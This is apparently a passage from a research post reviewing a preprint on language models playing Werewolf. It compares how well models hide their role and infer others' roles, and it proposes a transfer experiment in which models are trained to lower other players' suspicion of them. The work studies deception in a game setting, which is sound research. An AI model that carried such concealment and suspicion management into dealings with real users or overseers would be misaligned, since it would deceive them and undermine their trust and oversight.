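| GLM-4-9B | 0.599 | 80.9% | 90% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.606 | 85.0% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 | 90.8% | 96% |
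| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.643 | 84.7% | 94% |

Qwen3.7-Max hid its role no better than the much smaller Qwen3-4B by this measure. This is a reason to doubt that hiding automatically improves with general ability, unless the trained village was unusually good at catching Qwen3.7-Max's style.

Three of these models also took the role-inference test. Qwen2.5-14B was the best of them at identifying werewolves before training and also the best at hiding its role. Qwen3-4B was slightly better than GLM-4-9B at identifying werewolves but worse at hiding its role. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though the same comparison across thirty would be informative.

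Zhang and colleagues define an influence reward for werewolves that would reward them when villagers suspect each other or avoid voting for a werewolf, but none of the full-game results is labelled as coming from training the werewolf side.

Parts of the preprint also look unfinished. It calls DeepSeek's role-inference curve for Avalon a placeholder until a stable run is complete, though this doesn't affect the Werewolf figures above. It attributes 178 blinded ratings of complete games to human participants, but a robustness check implies that Qwen3.7-Plus provided some of them. The ratings favoured the trained village for both role inference and influence, but it is unclear how far they reflect human judgement.

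### An experiment that would test the link

The win rates of CaM-Wolf's werewolves can't settle the question, because they don't measure hiding alone. A transfer experiment could measure hiding directly by training copies of the same model in different ways:

- **Role inference only:** the copy reads games from a villager's seat and earns a reward for naming the werewolves.
- **Hiding only:** the copy plays a werewolf and earns a reward when the other players' private suspicion of it falls, much like the impostors of Sarkar and colleagues. Wins and night kills earn nothing.
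- **Control:** the copy receives the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as producing valid moves.

All three copies would then play werewolves against the same unfamiliar villagers. The program would choose the night victims at random, so that no copy could gain an advantage by finding the Seer. After each statement, the villagers would privately rate their suspicion of every player, and the werewolf would privately predict how they would rate it. In a separate test, all three copies would try to identify the werewolves in the same set of unfamiliar games.

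The result that matters most is whether the copy trained on role inference hides better than the control. The werewolf's predictions help explain why:

| Hides better than the control | Predicts suspicion better than the control | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | role inference helps a werewolf judge the group and stay hidden |
| yes | no | role inference helps it talk like a villager |
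| no | yes | it reads the group better but can't use this, or doesn't need it |
| no | no | role inference and suspicion inference are largely separate |

The reverse test measures whether the copy trained to hide its role becomes better at naming werewolves. The copy might improve if it has learnt which statements arouse suspicion and recognises when others avoid them, but there is little reason to expect this if it has only learnt to copy the other players. Transfer in only one direction would also be meaningful, and the correlations between models couldn't show it.

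If the villagers exile the control in 40% of games and better hiding lowers this to 30%, researchers would need about 350 games per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own arithmetic). They would also need to repeat the training several times, because the gains varied considerably between runs in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Half of the experiment requires little new training, because the models that have already learnt role inference could play the werewolf as they are.
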